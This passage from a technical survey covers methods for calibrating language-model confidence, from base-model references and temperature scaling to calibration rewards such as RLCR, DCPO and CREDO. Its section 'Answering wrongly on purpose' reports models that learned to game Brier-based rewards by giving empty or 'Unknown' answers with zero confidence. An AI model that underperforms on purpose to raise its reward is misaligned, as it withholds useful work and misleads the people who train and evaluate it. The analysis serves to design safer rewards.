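the divergence between the base model's option probabilities and the tuned model's softened ones. A graded answer only shows which option was right, whereas the base model supplies a whole distribution, so a few questions go further. The team put its five examples in all 120 possible orders and used the last question of each, where the base model had four solved examples to learn from.

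Fitting the tuned model's temperature $T$ to the base model's confidence works poorly when the two models choose different options. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives A 90% while the base model gives it 40%. No temperature can push A below 50%, so the best-fitting temperature is infinite. Such questions pull $T$ upward and leave the tuned model underconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes DACA, a method that drops these questions and fits $T$ only where the models agree. On MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for a temperature fitted to graded answers.

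They argue that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This holds for two options but not always for four, because the base model's favourite may be the tuned model's close second. *SupportCal* shows that a finite temperature is best exactly when the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds their unweighted average.

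Dropping disagreements can also discard a lot of data. In the models that *SupportCal* examined, the median rate of disagreement was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on a set of maths questions. Its method keeps every question but gives disagreements less weight. It divides the probability the base model gives the tuned model's choice by the probability it gives its own favourite. If these are 0.20 and 0.50, the ratio is 0.4. The method then multiplies this by the average of the same ratio in other base models of similar size. If that average is 0.5, the question counts for 0.2 of an agreement. Over 12 models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 0.051, compared with 0.067 for DACA. About a third of that gain came from one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.029.

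### Matching the layers as well as the output

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compare the base and tuned models layer by layer. They convert each layer's activations into probabilities for the answer options, as if that layer were the last. When the two models give the same answer, these probabilities stay close across the layers and only the final confidence is inflated. When the answers differ, the gap between the models' probabilities jumps at some middle layer.

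For each question, Dual-Align finds the layer with the largest jump. From that layer to the last, it takes the chosen option's logit at each layer, turns these logits into shares that sum to 1, and computes the entropy of the shares. The loss combines the divergence from the base model's final probabilities with the squared difference between the two models' entropies, and the entropy term counts more when the jump is larger. The method still produces a single temperature, which can then be used without the base model.

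| Model, on MMLU | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. It describes low entropy as rigid, uniform confidence across the layers, but equal logits at every layer would give the highest entropy. A larger $T$ evens out the shares and raises the entropy, so the second part of the loss may be just another way to find a sensible temperature. The gains are also uneven. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Dual-Align had an ECE of 0.094 and 0.092, only slightly below DACA's 0.103 and 0.110.

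### A temperature for every token

All these methods apply the same correction to a whole task. This works poorly for free text, where most tokens are connecting words and only a few carry the fact that could be wrong. In the Stanford paper *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues add one network layer that reads the model's last hidden state and outputs a separate temperature for each token. The ranking of possible next tokens stays the same at every step.

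The team trained this layer on general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The loss rewards a high probability for the model's most likely next token when that token matches the one in the example, and otherwise pushes the probabilities toward an even spread over the whole vocabulary. The training therefore needs example text but no correct answers for the task on which people will use the model.

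| Llama 2 Chat | Test | Uncorrected ECE | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| 13B | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The single temperature did badly here partly because the team fitted it to the same instruction data, where the connecting words dominate. The new method did less well on Brier score. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, the score was 0.200 both before and after the per-token correction, and 0.185 with one temperature. Since the per-token correction more than halved ECE but left the Brier score unchanged, the adjusted confidences probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the original ones. A per-token temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, for better or worse, which a single temperature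 can barely do. The method also did little for Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, where ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254.

### Scoring the answer with the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates confidence without a temperature. In its simpler version, the tuned model writes its answer, and the base model then reads the question and that answer. The confidence is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. If the tuned model gave its three tokens 0.99 each and the base model gives them 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.75.

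This means running two models. The cheaper version learns a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden state to the base model's:

$$h_{\text{base}} \approx W h_{\text{tuned}} + b.$$

The team fits $W$ and $b$ on up to 10,000 questions without using the correct answers. It then feeds the mapped state through the base model's output layer to get the probabilities. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

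| Question set | Uncorrected | Linear map | Base model rescores | Temperature from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

The graded temperature does best on every set, but only because the team fitted it to that set. When they fitted it on one set of trivia-style questions and used it on another, its ECE was 0.089 higher on average for this model, and up to 0.216 higher across the three model families they tried. Accuracy differs between the sets, and a temperature fitted to one level of accuracy is wrong for another. The linear map did equally well on sets it was not fitted to.

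The map also provides evidence on whether post-training erases a model's uncertainty. It is trained without graded answers, so unlike a probe, it cannot have learned calibration from the labels. On TriviaQA, the tuned model's last hidden state must therefore still contain most of the information the base model would have needed for a calibrated estimate.

### When the base model is a poor guide

In the bottom three rows, even the base model's own scores have an ECE of 0.19 to 0.30, so the premise fails there. One reason may be that the scores average token probabilities. If the base model gives the first token of a name 0.30 and the next two 0.95 and 0.97, the average is 0.74, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.28. Because the average is seldom low, it will look calibrated on questions the model mostly gets right and overconfident on harder ones. Another problem is that SQuAD's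 questions are about particular passages, which the prompt left out.

A calibrated base model can also be a poor reference for the tuned model's confidence, because post-training usually raises accuracy. If the base model is right 60% of the time and the tuned model 75%, a tuned model that matches the base model's average confidence is underconfident by 15 points. The more post-training improves a model's ability, the worse the base model is as a reference.

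Reasoning models are the extreme case. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested confidence taken from base models on reasoning models and found it poorly calibrated. Apple's tests also found poor calibration in base models that reason before answering. A base model that reads a long argument ending in "safe" will probably assign "safe" a high probability, whether or not the argument is sound.

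Both methods also require access to the base model. He and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Tan and colleagues say their method may not suit closed models because it needs the base model's output layer.

### Users who cannot see the logits

Some closed models provide the probabilities of answer letters, and a base model from another developer can then help calibrate them. DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070 using the open base version of Gemma 3 12B as its reference. This only works for multiple-choice questions, and it depends on the much smaller reference model being calibrated on the subject.

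A user who cannot see a model's probabilities can estimate its confidence by asking it for a number or by asking the same question repeatedly. Zollo and colleagues compared both methods on nine open reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions. They also developed a third method that needs no graded answers and, once set up, only one reply per question.

Comparing two replies to one question gives little information about how consistent the model is, but a user can pool comparisons across questions with similar scores. If the second reply agrees with the first on 62 of 100 such questions, the confidence for those scores should be 0.62. For closed models, the score comes from a separate open model, which turns the question and the reply into a list of numbers. A small classifier then learns from repeated replies to predict agreement.

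| Method | Replies needed for each new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 1, plus a second request for the number | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Learned from agreement, using an outside model | 1 | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The model's stated confidence did worst, even with the best of ten prompts. Learning from agreement corrected the level of confidence with little compute, but drawing 100 samples was much better at identifying wrong answers. The team tested the method on open models without using their internals, so the team has not yet shown that it works on the largest closed models.

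Both agreement methods give high confidence to any mistake that the model makes every time. Graded answers would expose such mistakes. When Zollo and colleagues trained their method on graded answers instead, with access to the models' internals, ECE fell to 0.051.

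## RLCR: rewarding a model for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed in July 2025, changes a model's training, whereas a temperature corrects the model after training. The model reasons, answers, and writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how closely $q$ matches that outcome.

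### Why the likelier answer always pays more

The RLCR reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one costs 0.25.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

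The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so choosing the less likely answer lowers the reward even if the model reports its confidence accurately.

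This reward equals twice the average score on Kalai and colleagues' exam over all confidence thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, if a right answer earns $1-t$ points and a wrong one loses $t$. Rescaling the exam's points this way doesn't change when it is best to answer. RLCR in effect trains on all the thresholds at once.

The square also has a drawback, which Damani and colleagues do not discuss. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to a right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to the RLCR reward. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 still adds 0.10 to the right-or-wrong reward but adds 0.17 to the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less than ordinary RLVR does on questions the model usually gets wrong, and more on those it usually gets right.

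### Results on trivia and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs. The team removed one of the two needed paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec later found to spoil proper scoring rules.

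The comparison model was trained the same way but with a right-or-wrong reward. The team also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the comparison model's answers. The table shows results on new HotpotQA questions and average results across six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
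|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate judge model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with accuracy about one point lower. The RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate because it stated nearly full confidence in every answer. On the other six datasets, RLVR raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed. This is better evidence that right-or-wrong rewards worsen the calibration of stated confidence than comparisons in which accuracy also rose.

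On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had the highest AUROC, 0.72. They separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, but they were far too high. Fitting a temperature might have corrected much of this overconfidence, but the team did not include this simple baseline. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other six datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the answer-token probabilities.

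An average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the ECE varies widely between the sets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model looked well calibrated only because its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100%.

An RLCR model analyzes its own uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence. Without this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its average reply fell from 249 tokens to 113. The RLVR model still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to write a similar analysis, so most of the calibration gain came from the reward. Another variant was trained with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. It matched RLCR's accuracy, but its ECE was 0.31, as expected from training on a single threshold.

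On mathematics, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. The separate judge model matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, to improve its analyses, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. Outside mathematics, this version had an accuracy of only 43.8%, against 50.9% for plain RLCR, because it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

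### Answering wrongly on purpose

The correctness term in the reward is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true chance of being right, $p$, earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.25 when that chance is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with $q = 0$ earns 0, the highest possible score. When Damani and colleagues continued training their RLVR model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible values, but its accuracy was also 0.

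A small correctness term does not close this loophole. If correctness has weight $w$, an honest attempt earns

$$w\,p - p(1-p) \;=\; p\,\bigl[\,p - (1-w)\,\bigr],$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below $1 - w$. On those questions, failing on purpose pays better than trying. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt, to compare with the 0 for a deliberate error.

| Chance of being right | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 (RLCR) |
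|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 40% | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

RLCR's equal weighting is thus the smallest weight on correctness that is safe for every question.

The logarithmic score makes it harder to stop a model from failing on purpose. With a correctness reward of 1, failing on purpose earns more expected reward than trying whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. No finite correctness reward fully removes the problem, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model guessed the next draw from five options with unknown odds. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, whereas the one trained with the Brier score guessed properly and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however,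 the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fail on purpose and reached 59.5% accuracy.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the exploit on realistic question sets and worked out which rewards allow it. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The reward must be a proper scoring rule, and a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero:

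$$f(0) \ge g(0).$$

The second condition is enough because it ensures that an honest model never gets a lower expected reward for an answer that is more likely to be correct. The model's expected reward is $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. For a proper score, the slope of this expression is $f(p) - g(p)$, since small changes in the stated confidence make no difference at the optimum. The gap $f - g$ never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it is not negative at zero, it is not negative anywhere. For a reward of correctness minus $k$ times the Brier score, $f(0) = 1 - k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the reward is safe only if $k$ is at most 1.

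The team trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on four question sets. The table shows accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, split by difficulty, and on the easiest third of DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays when p is below | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
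| Brier score only | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| RLCR | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, since a model that exploits the loophole should give up on the questions it would probably miss. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

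Models do not always exploit this loophole. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term left accuracy unchanged, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues do not establish why. A model that answers most training questions correctly may rarely try a zero-confidence answer, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries.

A safe reward can still lead to lower accuracy. One of the team's rewards satisfies all its conditions but gives only about half as much reward as RLCR does for improving on questions the model usually gets wrong. With this reward, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when only correctness was rewarded. Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe the safe rewards as largely matching correctness-only training. The lower accuracy suggests that the weak incentive on hard questions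 matters in practice.

The team also built safe rewards that punish underconfidence less than overconfidence, or the reverse. All of them have the same best confidence, $q = p$, but the trained models tended to err in the direction that was punished less. A developer can therefore choose which error the model is more likely to make.

### Keeping the accuracy

RLCR's theorem describes the best possible behavior, which real training may not reach. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the weight on the Brier term and found that better calibration usually came with lower accuracy. (Weights above 1 also open the loophole.) They concluded that the outcome of a single attempt is too noisy a target for confidence, and replaced it with a comparison within one chain of reasoning.

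The RLCM method cuts the reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer several times from each one, and records how often those answers are right. A point is "promising" if at least half of its answers are right. A probe, trained separately on the same answers with the logarithmic loss, estimates confidence from the model's hidden state at each point. The extra reward is the probe's average confidence at promising points minus its average at the others. If the probe gives 0.6 and 0.9 at two promising points and 0.3 and 0.5 at two unpromising ones, the reward is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35.

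This reward is largest when confidence is 1 at every promising point and 0 elsewhere, so it is not a proper scoring rule. Any calibration comes from the probe's own training. The reward is meant to make the model write reasoning in which good and bad progress are easier to tell apart.

Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation of the trade-off. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its confident solutions are right more often than its hesitant ones. Training can lower its average confidence by making confident solutions rarer, but this also makes right solutions rarer. They prove that, if each solution has a fixed confidence, the training steps for accuracy and calibration then point in opposing directions. A model that states its confidence can avoid this conflict by writing the same solution with a lower number, but a single reward for the whole reply doesn't single out the number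 for correction.

Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the two parts of the reply separately. The reasoning and answer receive the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the confidence receives a reward equal to minus the distance between the stated number and a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of all sampled answers to the question that were right. If six of eight attempts succeed, that share is 0.75, a much steadier signal than a single 1 or 0.

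Both parts of the target help. Without the individual outcomes, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209, probably because the group accuracy is the same for every attempt at a question, so the model can learn from it only how hard the question is. Without the group accuracy, the model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. Without the split, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Splitting does not always help, though. Damani and colleagues had tried a similar split on HotpotQA, giving the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence of a model that had finished RLVR. Its ECE was 0.08, worse than ordinary RLCR's 0.03.

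DCPO's use of absolute distance is a weakness. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time and the two signals are weighted equally. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its solutions are right, it minimizes the average absolute distance by always reporting the median target, 0.85, which is 15 points too high. With squared distance, it would report the mean, 0.70.

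### Reading the confidence instead of writing it

In RLCR and DCPO, the model samples its confidence as text, one number per reply. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this sampling is itself a problem. If the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 otherwise, its average is 0.70, but the random variation adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation. In practice, models also use the same few numbers for right and wrong answers. Sampling also prevents the training algorithm from directly calculating how a small change in the model would change its confidence, so the algorithm must infer this from scattered rewards.

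CREDO, their method, reserves two tokens, which we can call H and L, and reads the confidence from the model's scores for them:

$$q = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)} = \sigma(z_H - z_L),$$

where $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the logits. This number varies smoothly, so the team trains it directly with the squared distance from a mixed target like DCPO's. The reasoning and answer still learn from the right-or-wrong reward. Attempts where confidence and outcome disagree most, such as a confident mistake, count for more.

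Fan and colleagues show that their mixed target is biased. Suppose the model solves a question half the time but correctly assigns one solution a 90% chance of being right. With eight attempts and equal weights, the target for that solution averages about 0.73. The target is right on average for the question, but too low for good solutions and too high for bad ones.

The direct training mattered most. Without it, ECE on mathematics rose from 0.094 to 0.232. Averaging confidence over the possible digits, instead of sampling one number, improved the older methods' AUROC but hardly changed their ECE. For GRPO on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, while ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192. The smooth scale also helps users who set a confidence threshold. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the most confident half of each model's answers,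 98.6% of CREDO's were correct, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's.

### Doubt about the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, address overconfidence on unfamiliar kinds of question. Their model states a confidence $q$ in its answer and another, $s$, in its reasoning. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\lambda_1 (q - s)^2 \;\text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_2\, s^2 \;\text{ if it is wrong}.$$

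This reward is meant to make the model confident in an answer only when it is also confident in the steps that led to it. Outside mathematics, Qwen3-8B trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.17 and an accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 0.22 and 51.0% for RLCR, and 0.48 and 47.2% for RLVR.

The penalty has a simpler effect that may explain much of the gain. With both weights at 1, the confidence that earns the most is

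$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)},$$

so an answer with a 70% chance of being right should get a stated confidence of 58%. The reward is safe against deliberate errors but is no longer proper, because it favours underconfidence. That bias lowers ECE on unfamiliar questions, where models trained with RLCR are still overconfident. It would raise ECE for a model that was already calibrated.

### The methods compared

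Each team compared its method with RLCR and with a right-or-wrong reward. The table gives accuracy and ECE on mathematics.

| Study | Model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | The team's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | DCPO: 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1%, 0.130 | 61.0%, 0.189 | RLCM: 61.8%, 0.091 |
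| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | CREDO: 75.3%, 0.094 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | RL-ARC: 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | RL-ARC: 66.1%, 0.15 |

RLCR lost accuracy in every row, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The loss was larger on some hard sets. Ma and colleagues report a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, though that test has only 30 problems. Because all four teams found a loss, a small drop in accuracy is fairly certain, at least when other teams implement RLCR.

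The ranking of the newer methods is much less certain, because each team's own method had the lowest ECE in its table. Fan and colleagues found that DCPO had an ECE of 0.217 on mathematics, worse than RLCR's 0.159, whereas Ma and colleagues had found DCPO slightly better than RLCR. The figure for CREDO comes from one training run, while the figures beside it are averages of three.

Wang and colleagues' row also mixes two measures of confidence: the number the model states for RLCR, and a probe fitted to graded answers for GRPO and RLCM. That explains how a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward could appear better calibrated than one trained with RLCR. The fair comparison in that row is between GRPO and RLCM, where RLCM lowered ECE from 0.130 to 0.091.

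### Correct minus stated probability

Models that choose from a fixed list of options need no written confidence, because they assign a probability to each option. Several such decision models appeared in 2026, and some use a very simple reward. The model samples option $a$, and the reward is

$$r_a = c_a - q_a,$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not, and $q_a$ is the probability the model gave it. A right choice at 90% earns only 0.1, and a wrong choice at 90% costs 0.9.

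*Narrow Decision Models* gives the short proof that this trains the Brier score. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the log probability of each sampled option in proportion to its reward, so the average training step is

$$\sum_a q_a\,(c_a - q_a)\,\nabla \ln q_a \;=\; \sum_a (c_a - q_a)\,\nabla q_a \;=\; -\tfrac12\,\nabla \sum_a (c_a - q_a)^2 .$$

The first equality holds because $q_a \nabla \ln q_a = \nabla q_a$, and the final sum is the Brier score over all the options. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the $-q_a$ is missing, so nothing counteracts the push towards certainty. Subtracting the average reward of $G$ samples from each reward multiplies the step by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction.

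The proof also shows that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the right option is known, because a developer can then minimize the Brier score directly and avoid the noise of sampling. *SanSi* does this and adds the logarithmic loss. Sampling is useful when a developer sees only the result of the option the model chose. For example, an office that sends a document to one department learns whether that department was right, but not which department would have been right if that one was wrong.

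The form of the reward can greatly affect accuracy. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) describes a run that used the Brier score itself as the reward for a sampled option, treating it as a fixed number in the training step. Accuracy on five-star film ratings fell from 63.6% to 11.1%, probably because of the same loophole as before. If the reward is minus the squared gap for the chosen option, a wrong option with a probability of 0.1 gets −0.01, while the right option with a probability of 0.3 gets −0.49, so training favours options to which the model already gives low probabilities. With the reward $c_a - q_a$, the right option gets 0.7 and the wrong one gets −0.1.

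Sampling noise can also cancel the benefit of a sound reward. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) compared training methods on a 4-billion-parameter decision model. Ordinary supervised training gave a calibration error of 0.051, and computing the gradient of a proper score directly, with some added terms, lowered it to 0.039. Learning from sampled answers gave a similar overall decision score but did not improve calibration. In both this study and CREDO's work on written reasoning, confidence improved most when the loss acted directly on the probability.

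### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need to know whether each training answer is right. Their tests on unfamiliar material also use questions with checkable answers, such as trivia, science exams and code, so they only measure how well calibration transfers from one kind of checkable question to another. Even this transfer is uneven. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an RLCR model trained on mathematics had an expected calibration error of 0.562 on graduate-level science questions.

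For open-ended requests, it is unclear what the confidence should refer to, since a page of advice may contain ten claims, eight of them right. Tan and colleagues say their theory does not cover partial credit. They describe one attempt to handle longer replies, in which the model gives a confidence for each sentence and a judge decides whether the sentence is true. The reward in that work depends only on calibration, so it doesn't train the model to write better answers.

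Fan and colleagues suggest training CREDO on scores from a reward model instead of right-or-wrong labels. The language model would then learn to predict whether the reward model will accept a reply. Suppose 60% of its replies are correct, and the reward model accepts 95% of the correct ones and half of the incorrect ones. Training would produce an average confidence of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.77, so the language model would be 17 percentage points overconfident about being correct even if it predicted acceptance perfectly. Since reward models tend to score confident prose higher, the error would probably be toward overconfidence.

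RLCR also has a gap in how it handles questions that can't be answered. When the HotpotQA paragraphs needed for an answer are missing, the reward treats "I can't tell from these documents" as wrong, so the best strategy is to guess and state a low confidence. Tan and colleagues ask whether a model should instead state with full confidence that the information is missing. A person who overlooks the confidence number would then learn that the documents don't contain the answer, rather than seeing only a guess.

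The experiments were also limited to models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and the teams measured the models' confidence soon after the calibration training. Developers of commercial assistants usually combine several kinds of post-training, including preference training that can reward confident language. None of these studies tested whether calibrated confidence survives that combination.

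## Colours, chances and word problems: should an aligned model's probabilities be calibrated at all?

All the repairs described so far assume that a model's probabilities should match how often it is right. The text of some prompts determines the right probabilities, so researchers can test a model without an answer key. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and Tommy grabs one without looking, the next word should be "red" with a probability of 99/197, or 50.2%. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. This looks like an error, but some researchers argue that a model trained to give the best response should put nearly all its probability on one response.

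### Marbles, trees and intervals

Lovering and colleagues wrote three sets of problems. About 165,000 concern colours, as in the marble example. Another 33,600 are short word problems, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The remaining 4,500 ask for a whole number drawn evenly from a short interval. They tested eight open models in base and chat versions, and four OpenAI chat models. They told the chat models to match their token probabilities to the numbers in the text.

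The team's error measure is in effect the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. The table gives its range over the eight open pairs.

| Problems | Probability on valid options, base | Same, chat | Distance from the right probabilities, base | Same, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.30–0.54 | 0.54–1.00 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Word problems | 0.42–0.63 | 0.69–1.00 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.48–0.60 |
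| Intervals | 0.82–0.96 | 0.78–1.00 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.22–0.71 |

The first two rows are unfair to the base models, which often continued the sentence with another word. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B put only 38% of its probability on the two colours, so even a perfect split between them would have left a distance of at least 0.44. The comparison is fairer for the intervals, where every chat model did worse than its base version. The chat models gave their most probable number an average probability of 66%, compared with 28% for the base models and a correct value of 23%.

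On colours and word problems, a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option had distances of 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, better than all 12 chat models. The models also made systematic errors unrelated to the numbers. Some favoured whichever option came first, others favoured the second, and particular words also affected the errors. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, Mixtral 8x7B gave purple a probability of almost 100%. When the team swapped the two colour names, the model still gave purple 90%.

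### The same failure in newer models

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten prompts about chance. Both models answered "heads" to every coin flip and "4" to every roll of a die. Asking for a fair die lowered GPT-4.1's probability for its answer only from 0.96 to 0.92, although the correct probability was 0.17.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the failure through training using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.30. The open model OLMo 2's average distance over five such targets was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Extra training does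 not in itself explain the rise. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained further on trillions of tokens, mostly code, scored 0.168, close to its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

The failure persists in models from 2026. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested models on 448 sampling tasks. A model passed a task if a statistical test found no significant difference between 100 of its answers and true random draws. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%.

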